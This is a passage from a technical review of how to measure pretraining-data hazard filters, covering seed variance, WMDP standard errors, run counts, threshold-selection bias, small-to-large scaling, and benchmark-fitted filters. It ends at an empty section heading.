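Chen and colleagues don't define the ±0.4 or report how many WMDP questions they used. At an accuracy of 33.7%, one pass over the 1,681 biology and chemistry questions in the published version has a standard error of 1.15 percentage points. The standard error would be 1.6 points for the 868 questions in O'Brien and colleagues' robust biology set and 0.8 points for all 3,668 WMDP questions, including those on cybersecurity. A standard error of 0.4 points would take about 14,000 questions, so the ±0.4 can't be the simple sampling error of one pass over WMDP.

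It might describe variation between checkpoints or training runs, which would leave out the error from the questions. It might also come from asking each question several times with different worked examples. About eight passes over the 1,681 questions would give 0.4 if the team treated every answer as a new question, but Miller warns against this because repeated answers to one question aren't independent. The table shows how much the choice matters:

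| Standard error of each accuracy | Error of the 33% reduction, independent scores | The same, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points, as printed | 5.5 points | 4 points |
| About 1.15 points (1,681 questions) | 16 points | 11 points |
| About 1.6 points (868 questions) | 22 points | 16 points |

Accounting for the correlation, the 2.9-point drop in the middle row is about 2.5 times its standard error. The filter probably lowered the score, but the reduction could be anywhere from about 10% to 55%. These figures also leave out seed error unless the printed ± includes it.

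### How much pretraining runs vary

The most useful measurements for large models come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten models of seven billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The table shows some of their results in percentage points. The last column gives standard errors calculated from their 95% intervals, which cover only the choice of questions.

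| Test | Questions | Average accuracy | Deviation between seeds | Question error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |

The standard deviation between seeds is larger than the standard error on five of the 14 tests in Madaan and colleagues' study, all of which have more than 3,600 questions. They observe that the seed deviation is generally well below the 95% interval, but that interval extends almost two standard errors each way. The pattern in the five tests makes sense, because adding questions reduces the standard error but does not remove the difference between runs when one is slightly worse at everything.

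ARC-Challenge is the closest match to the WMDP sets in *Deep Ignorance*, with a similar number of questions and similar accuracy. A deviation of about 0.8 points between seeds is therefore a reasonable first guess for a test of weapons knowledge on a model of that size. On the multiple-choice version of MMLU, these models scored at about the level of guessing but varied more between seeds than independent guesses would. One possible reason is that some seeds favoured one answer letter. One run can apparently score a point higher than another on such a test without any difference in knowledge.

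Smaller models show the same kind of variation, and occasionally a training run fails. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) collected ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with a different seed for both the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with much lower accuracy than the others. If two runs in 50 fail like this, about 8% of comparisons between one filtered and one unfiltered run will include a failed one. The failure could hide a working filter's effect if it occurs in the unfiltered run, or make a useless filter look effective if it occurs in the filtered run. Developers can often spot the problem in the training loss, but they should decide what counts as a failed run before they see the weapons scores.

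van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual answers on two science tests. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was only about 0.5 between runs of the same size, although their average accuracies were similar. A list of questions that a filtered model gets wrong and the baseline gets right will therefore include many that a second baseline would also have missed.

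A seed controls both the initial weights and the data order, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how much each affects the loss. Across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Either change alone produces most of the variation, so Madaan and colleagues probably missed little of the variation by keeping the data order fixed.

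These deviations are much smaller than the effect of a good filter on forget-domain loss. Document filtering in *DETER* raised loss on medical articles by more than 0.2 nats, over 25 times as much. Effects on the retain domain can be much smaller. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtering changed loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, about as much as a new seed changes the language model's loss. Protein models may vary less or more, but a difference of that size in a single pair of runs shouldn't count as either harm or benefit.

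It is unclear whether giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same seed makes the comparison less noisy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short warm-up on artificial data with three seeds. The baseline averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across its tests, and the warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gains varied less than the baselines, which is weak evidence that runs with the same seed tend to score high or low together. Three pairs are too few to establish this, and a filter changes which documents are in each training batch, so matching seeds would probably cancel less of the random variation. On a grammar test in the same experiment, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so a single pair of runs could have shown either a loss or a gain.

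### Measures with more signal for their noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared 30 benchmarks by how well they separate models trained on different data. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(\max_j m_j - \min_j m_j)/\bar{m}}{\text{sd}(\text{last checkpoints})/\bar{m}}$$

where the m's are the final scores of models trained on 25 different collections. The top is the spread between the best and worst model, and the bottom is how much the score jumps around at the end of a single run. They calculated it for ordinary scores, such as accuracy, and for bits per byte on the correct answer, which is task loss in other units:

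| Test | SNR, ordinary score | SNR, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 |

Low noise isn't enough by itself. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, barely varies between checkpoints, but it also barely separates the models.

Madaan and colleagues also favour continuous measures, but they use a different ratio, the average score divided by the seed deviation. Multiple-choice MMLU has a ratio of 52 even though the models were practically guessing. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing before dividing reduces the ratio to less than 2. With the same subtraction, the cloze version of MMLU has a ratio of about 100 for accuracy and about 50 for the probability of the answer, assuming guessing would give a probability of 25%. For the cloze version of ARC-Challenge, the ratios are about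 17 and 26. So a continuous measure isn't always better, and for models of this strength, switching from multiple choice to cloze matters far more than switching from accuracy to a continuous measure.

For a hazard filter, the relevant signal is the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, which neither project measured. Task loss will probably detect the smallest gaps, so it makes sense to use it to detect an effect and to use cloze accuracy to check that the effect reflects missing knowledge, as long as the unfiltered model scores well above chance on the cloze questions.

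Averaging results over several checkpoints makes differences between runs easier to detect and takes little extra compute. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found a paired gap of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Heineman and colleagues suggest using the variation between late checkpoints as a substitute for the variation between seeds, because it needs no extra training. They tested this by training 20 models of one billion parameters, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds.

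That correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are the same size. On ARC-Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. Madaan and colleagues found a standard deviation across seeds of twice that on the same test, though for larger models. All the checkpoints in a run share the same seed, so averaging them can't correct for an unlucky seed.

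### How many runs to train

Suppose a developer wants to detect a true gap of δ points between filtered and unfiltered models, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. The number of runs needed in each arm (one arm filtered, one unfiltered) is

$$n = \frac{2(z_a + z_b)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value z_a sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value z_b sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80%. With these values, n is about 15.7 σ²/δ². Miller gives a formula of the same form for the number of questions.

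The formula treats σ as known. A developer who has to estimate it from the same few runs should use a t-test, which demands a larger gap when there are few runs. The last column allows for that:

| True gap, if σ is 1 point | Runs per arm, simple formula | Runs per arm, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 1 | 3 |
| 3 points | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 6 |
| 1 point | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 points | 63 | 64 |

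For a gap of two points, the t-test has a power of only about 66% with four runs per arm and 79% with five. A common shortcut, accurate enough for planning, is to add one run per arm to the number the simple formula gives.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) illustrates the formula with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The difference between them was not significant with five runs each but was significant with ten. It was about 1.3 standard deviations, and for a difference of that size the simple formula also gives ten runs each.

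This many runs would be hard to manage in pretraining. One run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 processors, so testing a single filter would occupy the same machines for two months with six runs per arm, and for almost six months with 17. More runs also don't remove the error from the questions. If the paired question error is 1.6 points, a true gap of two points will often be undetectable even with a hundred runs.

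σ is hard to estimate from a few runs. With three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one, and with ten runs, from 0.7 to 1.8 times. Developers can train many small models to get a better estimate, or use one from published runs, but then they have to assume that it applies to their own model and test.

Some recent studies of training data repeat their runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages by training 400-million-parameter models with five seeds for each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with deviations of about 0.004, and every run of the better method scored higher than every run of the other. The original single runs gave the same ranking but overstated the gap by about 14%. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used three seeds for each of 12 combinations of selection method and data. The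 differences were statistically significant, but the paper treats them as descriptive because it used so few seeds.

### One run per filter

Experiments with larger models rarely repeat training runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. It describes this as uncommon and cites two comparisons at one to eight billion parameters that used a single run per method.

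Most studies of hazard filters don't measure variation between pretraining runs. The protein researchers used a single seed per model and report some very small p-values, but these treat proteins or laboratory datasets as the sample. Such a p-value shows that two particular models differ on viral proteins in general, but not that two new models would differ by the same amount. O'Brien and colleagues calculate their error bars from three repeats of each attack and four fine-tuning runs per model, so these don't cover variation from pretraining either.

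Random variation between runs is less of a problem for large effects. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.8 points and the paired standard error from the choice of questions is 1.6 points, the gap between two of O'Brien and colleagues' models on the 868 multiple-choice questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The strong filter's effect of 7.6 points is almost four times that, and its effect of 11.9 points on the cloze questions is even clearer. But the four filters' multiple-choice scores span only 2.8 points, so the experiment can't rank them.

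Testing several model sizes can partly make up for not repeating runs with different random seeds. In the protein study, the effect of filtering on viral loss grew with each increase in size across five models, from eight million to three billion parameters. Five unrelated numbers would be in increasing order only once in 120 times, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance, although the exact effect at any one size remains uncertain.

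### Testing many thresholds

A developer who tries many filters or thresholds gives chance more opportunities. If none of them has any effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

for m tests. It is 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests this raises the number of runs needed per arm by about 70%.

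The tests usually aren't independent, because developers compare every filter with the same unfiltered model. If a lucky seed raised that model's score on weapons questions by a point, every filter looks a point more effective than it is. The unfiltered model should therefore get more runs than any single filter. For a fixed total number of runs, the errors are smallest when it gets about √k times as many as each filter, where k is the number of filters. With four filters, that means twice as many.

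Picking the best result also exaggerates it. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and gave detailed figures for one, 0.939. Suppose there were ten equally good thresholds and each accuracy had an independent error of 0.4 points. The lowest weapons score would be about 0.6 points too low on average, which would add about 7 percentage points to the reported reduction. The true bias is probably smaller, since different thresholds should have different effects and the team also considered harmless abilities. Training new models at the chosen threshold with new seeds, and reporting only those runs, would remove the bias.

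On the retain domain, too much noise makes a filter look better because it can hide losses. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities, but with an error of 0.4 points on each score, a drop of up to 1.1 points would not be significant. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The developer decides in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The protein researchers did this with a limit of 0.02 nats for non-viral proteins, and their filtered models passed easily. However, each test compared a single pair of models across 3,000 proteins, so a developer who wanted the same assurance about the filter itself would have to repeat the training runs.

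## Whether small training runs predict the effect on large models

A developer who tests filters on small models may want to predict which filter will work best on a large model, how large its effect will be, or whether the large model will still be dangerous. Small runs seem to rank filters fairly well and often underestimate their effects on large models, but they are a poor guide to whether the large model will be dangerous.

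### Ranking the filters

The largest test of small runs compared whole collections of training text, not hazard filters. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, using three random seeds for each combination of 25 "data recipes" and 14 model sizes from four million to one billion parameters. The recipes differ in their sources, how strictly duplicates were removed, and which quality filter selected the text. The team scored each model by its average cloze accuracy on ten question benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that scored higher in small models also scored higher in the one-billion-parameter models, whose scores were averaged over three seeds.

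Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two data recipes would do better at full size for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. The share of correct predictions rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute. Some of the errors may come from noise in the large models' results. For some recipes, the standard deviation between runs was as high as two percentage points, enough to put two similar recipes in the wrong order even after averaging three runs.

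Ranking recipes at a single small size can't reveal a crossover, where one recipe is better for small models and another for large ones. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes could in principle predict one. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none led to better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. They often saw the recipes' curves cross but found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Extrapolation probably failed to help because the errors in the fitted curves were as large as the differences between recipes.

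The choice of measure mattered more. On five of the ten benchmarks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer predicted the large models' accuracy better than the small models' accuracy did. With measures of this kind, several benchmarks were more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the full compute, about enough to train a ten-million-parameter model. These included two programming tests on which small models' accuracy was useless as a predictor. Two mathematics tests remained unpredictable with either measure.

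The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may show how much the model has been exposed to the subject. That is useful for judging a hazard filter, which is meant to reduce exposure, but a small model can be familiar with virology terms without knowing a procedure. When the trial models were close to full size, accuracy and other measures that penalise wrong answers were better predictors. A developer who scales up in stages should therefore expect to change measures as the models grow.

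### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe at a given size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can rank the recipes wrongly, because the best settings depend on the data and companies tune them for the final model. Small runs should therefore try to identify which data would be best after tuning.

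They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a popular web collection and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original was better at one common learning rate, both in loss and on benchmarks, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. The effect of a single training step on validation loss is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

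where η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training data, ∇ℓ_val is the same for the validation text, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term is large when the training data resemble the validation text. The second is the cost of overshooting.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, one training step at learning rate η changes the loss by −10η + 10η² on dataset A and by −8η + 4η² on dataset B. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.90 and B by 0.76. At η = 0.5, A lowers it by 2.5 and B by 3.0, so changing only the learning rate reverses the ranking of the datasets.

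Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning target models of up to one billion parameters separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three small models at much lower rates. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to ranking about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly. So the standard method did about as well here as in *DataDecide*, and the lower learning rate removed nearly half of the errors.

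Both projects concern general data quality, so their findings may not apply to hazard filters. Hazard filters usually remove a few per cent of the text, while many of the data recipes they compared are entirely different collections. Filtering should therefore change the best learning rate less, which makes a reversed ranking less likely. But two similar filters may also differ less in their effects, so a small disturbance could reverse their ranking.

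Another drawback of the very low learning rate is that it ranks datasets mainly by how closely they resemble the validation text, and a model trained that way learns very little. With hazardous validation text, it would probably show which filter leaves more text of that kind, which is close to what a document-level metric already measures. It would be a poor test of whether the remaining text teaches a model anything useful. Repeating the runs at two or three ordinary learning rates would be more informative. If the filters' ranking changes between those rates, the developer shouldn't trust either ranking.

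### Rankings of actual filters

Less evidence exists about hazard filters themselves, but most of it suggests that small runs do predict the effect on large models. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so a developer who had compared only the smallest models would have chosen the right method.

*DETER* found the same order at four sizes, along with one reversal between other methods. The table shows how much each method raised loss on the correct answers to medical questions, in nats, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size:

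| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.39 | 2.39 | 3.54 | 3.94 |
| 224M | 1.24 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 4.19 |
| 521M | 1.37 | 2.61 | 5.10 | 4.79 |
| 1,030M | 1.27 | 3.04 | 4.69 | 4.09 |

Suppression during pretraining looked better than the unlearning method RMU at the two smaller sizes and worse at the two larger ones. The researchers used weaker suppression for the largest model, but the order had already changed at 521 million parameters, where the settings were the same as for the smaller models. With one pretraining run per method and size, chance could have caused the reversal. RMU, as a post-training method, may also depend on model size differently from a method that acts throughout training. Small runs are probably more reliable for comparing two thresholds of one classifier than two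 kinds of safeguard.

A developer can keep more than one candidate from the small runs. Wang and colleagues also measured how much worse a team's result would be if it tested only the few best recipes from the small runs at full size. At standard learning rates, a team that kept very few could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe. Carrying several filters forward to a medium-sized run helps protect against this and takes little compute.

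### How the effect changes with size

Several projects have trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes, and most found that the gap between them widens as models get larger. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token filtering with placeholders. Both kinds of filter had smaller effects on smaller models, so a test at 61 million parameters would have greatly understated their effects at 1.8 billion.

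In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the range to five billion parameters. They trained models on web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus four small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The four collections together contained 1% as much text as the rest. For the scaling test, they kept the virology collection in the filtered models' training data and removed the other three. As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on virology and general text. The two largest sizes, two and five billion parameters, had only one run each.

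*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* trained models with eight million to three billion parameters. Its results section reports that removing viral proteins from the training data significantly raised the loss on viral proteins at every size, though its summary lists this finding only from 35 million parameters up. The increase in loss grew with each step in model size. Since all the models trained on the same amount of data, increasing model size alone seems to be enough to strengthen the effect of filtering.

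Filtering also lowered the rank correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects on viral proteins, by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at three billion. The change was not significant at the three smaller sizes, so a team using this test at 150 million parameters could have concluded that the filter did nothing. This is partly because the test uses only 31 sets of viral measurements, while the loss is measured on more than 5,000 viral sequences, so the test can miss a small effect. Still, the gains from scaling, described below, show that the effect at eight million parameters must have been almost exactly zero.

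The third test was predicting which parts of a protein touch. Removing all viruses from the training data caused no material loss of precision on viral proteins at the two smallest model sizes, but lowered it by 1.58 points at 150 million parameters, 1.70 at 650 million and 2.80 at three billion. The trend runs in the same direction on all three tests, but the effect becomes visible at different model sizes.

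### Why small models understate the gap

A small model learns little about viruses or medicine even from unfiltered data, so filtering can't reduce its capabilities much. The protein study attributes the widening gap to this, since its unfiltered models improved faster with size on viral proteins than its filtered models did.

Roland and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language models, though they call it speculation. A small model lowers its loss on a nuclear physics paper mostly by learning grammar, common words and the usual form of a paper, all of which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned those things and improves by learning nuclear physics, which a model trained on filtered data can't do.

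Differences between virus families in the protein study fit this account. The filter tended to do more damage on families that the unfiltered model predicted better. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about 78% of the total rise in loss in the three-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation for mutation effects fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the influenza family (across nine sets of measurements). The small drop for influenza could mean that the filter doesn't work on influenza, or that the unfiltered model had not yet learned enough about influenza for the filter to matter. A developer worried about influenza would need to test a larger model to find out.

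*DETER* seems to contradict the trend. Its document filter raised loss on medical answers by 1.2 to 1.4 nats at every model size in the table above, with no sign that the effect grew with size. The token filter's effect did grow, though part of the last increase came from a stricter filter, which removed 20% of the tokens instead of 15%.

Part of the disagreement may come from the units. The slowdown depends on the ratio of the filtered model's loss to the unfiltered model's, so a constant difference between them produces a larger slowdown as the losses fall. Suppose a filter always adds 1.3 nats, and unfiltered loss falls with compute as a power law with an exponent of 0.1. If the unfiltered loss is 4.0, the slowdown is about 17. If a larger model brings the unfiltered loss down to 3.0, the slowdown is about 37. *DETER* and Rathi and Radford could therefore have found much the same thing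 and reported it differently. Before extrapolating a rising slowdown, a developer should check whether the difference in raw loss also grows.

### A wider gap with a more capable model

A widening gap sounds reassuring, but the filtered model can still be getting better at the hazardous subject. The gap widens whenever the unfiltered model improves faster. Rathi and Radford describe their result in these terms, as a smaller scaling exponent on the forget domain. If the unfiltered loss is kC^(−α) and the filtered loss is k′C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then the slowdown is

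$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{k'}{k}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute. Dividing C by the slowdown gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one, and this grows too, in proportion to C^(β/α), as long as β is above zero. Here is an invented example with α at 0.10 and β at 0.05:

| Training compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Gap in nats | Slowdown | Equivalent unfiltered compute |
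|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.85 | 3.54 | 0.70 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 900 | 2.03 | 2.99 | 0.96 | 49 | 18 |

From the first row to the last, the slowdown and the equivalent unfiltered compute both grow 30-fold. If an unfiltered model became dangerous at a compute of 10, the filtered model would reach the same loss at about 265. The filter delays the capability, but a developer who trains at 900 will have passed that point, even though the filter looks more effective at 900 than at any smaller size.

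Published results show the same pattern. In the protein study, scaling from eight million to three billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The difference between those gains, 0.125, equals the whole gap at three billion parameters, so the gap at eight million must have been close to zero. The filtered model got 36% of the unfiltered model's improvement on viral mutations (95% interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on non-viral proteins. Filtering therefore blocked most of the benefit of scaling on viruses, but the largest filtered model still predicted viral mutations better than the smallest unfiltered one.

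The language models probably improved in the same way. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, while their smallest, with 61 million, did worse than an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models therefore improved considerably in absolute terms over the range of model sizes in which filtering became more effective.

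Even if a small run predicts the slowdown perfectly, it can't show whether the large model will be dangerous. The developer also needs to know how capable a model trained on unfiltered data with the equivalent compute would be, and whether two models with the same loss are equally useful to someone building a weapon. The small model's scores on test questions don't solve the problem, because a larger model trained on the same filtered text can score well above chance even if the small one didn't.

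### Large models and the text that slips through

All the trends above could also reverse. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. A curve fitted to smaller models would not predict this reversal, because that ability would appear only above the sizes tested.

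Shilov and colleagues make a related argument from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change a model's behaviour. They cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If the hazardous documents that a filter misses work the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters. If a collection has 50,000 hazardous documents, a filter with 98% recall will miss 1,000 of them. In a collection ten times as large with the same mix, it would miss 10,000, and keeping the number at 1,000 would take 99.8% recall.

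The analogy is imperfect because an attacker writes planted documents to have as much influence as possible, and they usually teach a simple response. A missed laboratory paper was written for other purposes and may cover only one step of a long procedure. The available scaling results also count somewhat against the worry, at least for small models. Rathi and Radford's classifier made many mistakes, and the number of missed medical tokens grew with the training data, but filtering still became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

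Roland and colleagues' scaling test is less reassuring on this point, because they treated their labels as accurate. In a separate experiment at 800 million parameters, they left half of the training data unlabelled, so the filter let through any hazardous text in that half. The filtered models' loss on the removed subjects then matched the unfiltered model's loss after 85% of its training, a slowdown factor of less than 1.2. A filter that misses half of the hazardous text is much worse than any developer would knowingly use. But they tested only one model size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the same miss rate does more harm in a larger model.

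A direct test of that would have to vary the miss rate and the model size together. Rathi and Radford's runs with randomly flipped labels nearly do this, but they stop at 521 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues varied both, from eight million to 64 million parameters, and found that larger models were less affected by missed text. They were testing an alternative to filtering, which confines what the model learns from labelled hazardous text to a few parameters and then deletes them. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text ends up in the same parameters. At 64 million parameters, a model that saw 144 million missed tokens of Spanish kept only as much as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. Filtering has no such mechanism, so this trend is not evidence that larger models are less affected by the text a filter misses.

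A model might also reason its way to hazardous facts even if a filter removed every document on the subject. These scaling studies can't measure this because their models were not trained to work through a problem at length, as many current models are. Reasoning should help much more with facts that follow from general principles, such as why a reaction needs cooling, than with facts that somebody had to discover by experiment, such as which of several similar strains grows best in a given medium. A filter's long-term value may therefore depend on how much of the hazardous knowledge comes from experiments.

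Researchers running small experiments can also label their data with models far more capable than the ones they train, as Rathi and Radford did. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling. If recognising subtle hazardous text takes nearly as much skill as using it, the filter could miss the text that only the new model can learn from.

### Beyond seven billion parameters

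Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond seven billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used models of 6.9 billion parameters, larger than any in the scaling studies above, but they tested weapons filtering only at that size, so their results can't show a trend. Roland and colleagues say that they have not checked whether their trends continue for the largest models. The size ratio between a 500-billion-parameter model and their largest model is the same as that between their largest and smallest. If the training text grows with the model, training the 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10,000 times as much compute as training their largest.

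An extrapolation over that distance depends heavily on the curve a developer chooses. In the invented example above, changing β from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the slowdown at a compute of 900 from 49 to about 97. The smallest model gives the same result for both values, so it can't be used to choose between them. A developer could train filtered and unfiltered models at three or more sizes and hold back the largest pair to check the curve's prediction. This would show whether the curve holds over the sizes tested, but the trend could still change at larger sizes, so a developer who relies on a filter for a much larger model has to test that model for hazardous capabilities after training.

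## Filters fitted to the questions that score them

Developers often build a hazard filter from the same material as the questions they later use to test it. Suppose a benchmark's questions come from a collection of papers, and a developer takes the filter's keywords from the same collection. The filter will be very good at removing those papers and others like them. A model trained on the remaining text will do badly on the benchmark, even if the filter let through most of the hazardous text on subjects the papers don't cover. The model really doesn't know those answers, but the developer can't conclude that it would do as badly on other hazardous questions.

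Let q be the share of the benchmark's questions on topics that the filter's material covers, and s the share of the whole forget domain that it covers. If filtering lowers accuracy by d_c points on covered topics and by d_u points on the rest, then

$$\text{measured drop} - \text{true drop} = (q - s)(d_c - d_u)$$

The error is zero if the filter works equally well everywhere. When the papers and the questions come from one project, q is close to 1 and s is almost certainly lower. The filter also probably works best on the topics that supplied its keywords. Both brackets are then positive, so the filter looks better than it is.

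The more familiar problem is test questions that leak into the training data, so that a model memorises the answers. Developers can look for leaks by comparing texts. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, for example, check training sets for exact copies of test questions and for near-copies that share most of their eight-word sequences. A search like this finds nothing wrong with a fitted filter, because the problem lies in what the developer removed. The two errors can also point in opposite directions. A leaked hazard question that survives filtering raises the filtered model's score and makes the filter look worse. (If the filter removes the leaked question and only the unfiltered model trains on it, the leak flatters the filter instead.)

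### How a filter comes to fit a benchmark

A filter can be fitted to a benchmark through shared source documents, the most obvious way, or through the choice of threshold. A developer who trains models at several thresholds, scores each on the benchmark and keeps the best is fitting the filter to the questions. Some of the best threshold's apparent advantage is luck, and would disappear if the models were retrained with new seeds. Some may be real but specific to those questions. If the threshold happens to remove a few web pages that answer several of them, its advantage will persist across new seeds and disappear only when the models are tested on new questions.

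A developer can also copy the definition of the hazard from the benchmark. WMDP's biology questions fall into six categories: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and "expanding access". A filter built on these categories treats a dangerous subject outside all six as harmless, and no question tests for it. Holding out some of the papers or questions doesn't help, because the subject is missing from all of them. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier with documents about offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep. That makes sense in an experiment on biology, but it shows how much a filter's definition of harmless text can depend on the benchmark.

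### Keywords and questions from the same papers

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from a collection of 24,453 hazardous papers that includes the sources of WMDP's biology questions. They asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to list scientific terms from these papers that rarely appear in ordinary text, then to confirm that each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. In the main text, they give the whole collection as the source of the terms, but in the appendix they give only 15,231 of the papers (62%). They also used these 15,231 papers as hazardous examples for the classifier.

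Besides WMDP, the researchers used 1,000 questions of their own, but these came from abstracts in the same collection. They also included more science than usual in the text for the final stage of training, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score. This made the filter's effect easier to see, but probably also larger than it would be with an ordinary mix of text.

Still, the filter removed far more than the benchmark's sources. The blocklist cut about 35 million documents from the first stage of training, roughly 1,400 for every paper in the collection, and its terms include some as general as "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). If the appendix correctly describes where the terms came from, none were taken from the hazardous papers used to test the blocklist, so its 98% recall on those papers suggests that it can catch hazardous papers it wasn't built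 from.

O'Brien and colleagues also limited how far repeated scoring could fit their filters to WMDP. They used labelled documents, not WMDP scores, to decide how specific a blocklist term had to be, and they tuned the classifier only a little to avoid overfitting. Llama 3.3 70B, which proposed the keywords and labelled the web pages, is unlikely to have been trained on WMDP's questions, because its training data reportedly ends before the benchmark's release. A developer who uses a newer model can't assume the same.

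Their fine-tuning experiment also gives some indirect evidence that the filter removed a lot of supporting text along with the source papers. The researchers trained the filtered models on the whole collection of those papers twice, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. If the filter had worked only by removing the papers, this training should have restored most of their score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may need more than two exposures to a fact to learn it.

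None of this tests the filter on hazardous biology outside the collection. The same experts chose both the papers that supplied the keywords and the papers used to measure recall, and they chose both for the same topics. A filter could catch nearly everything on those topics and much less on others, and it would still have high recall, and a model trained on the filtered data would still have a low WMDP score.

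### WMDP answers as test documents

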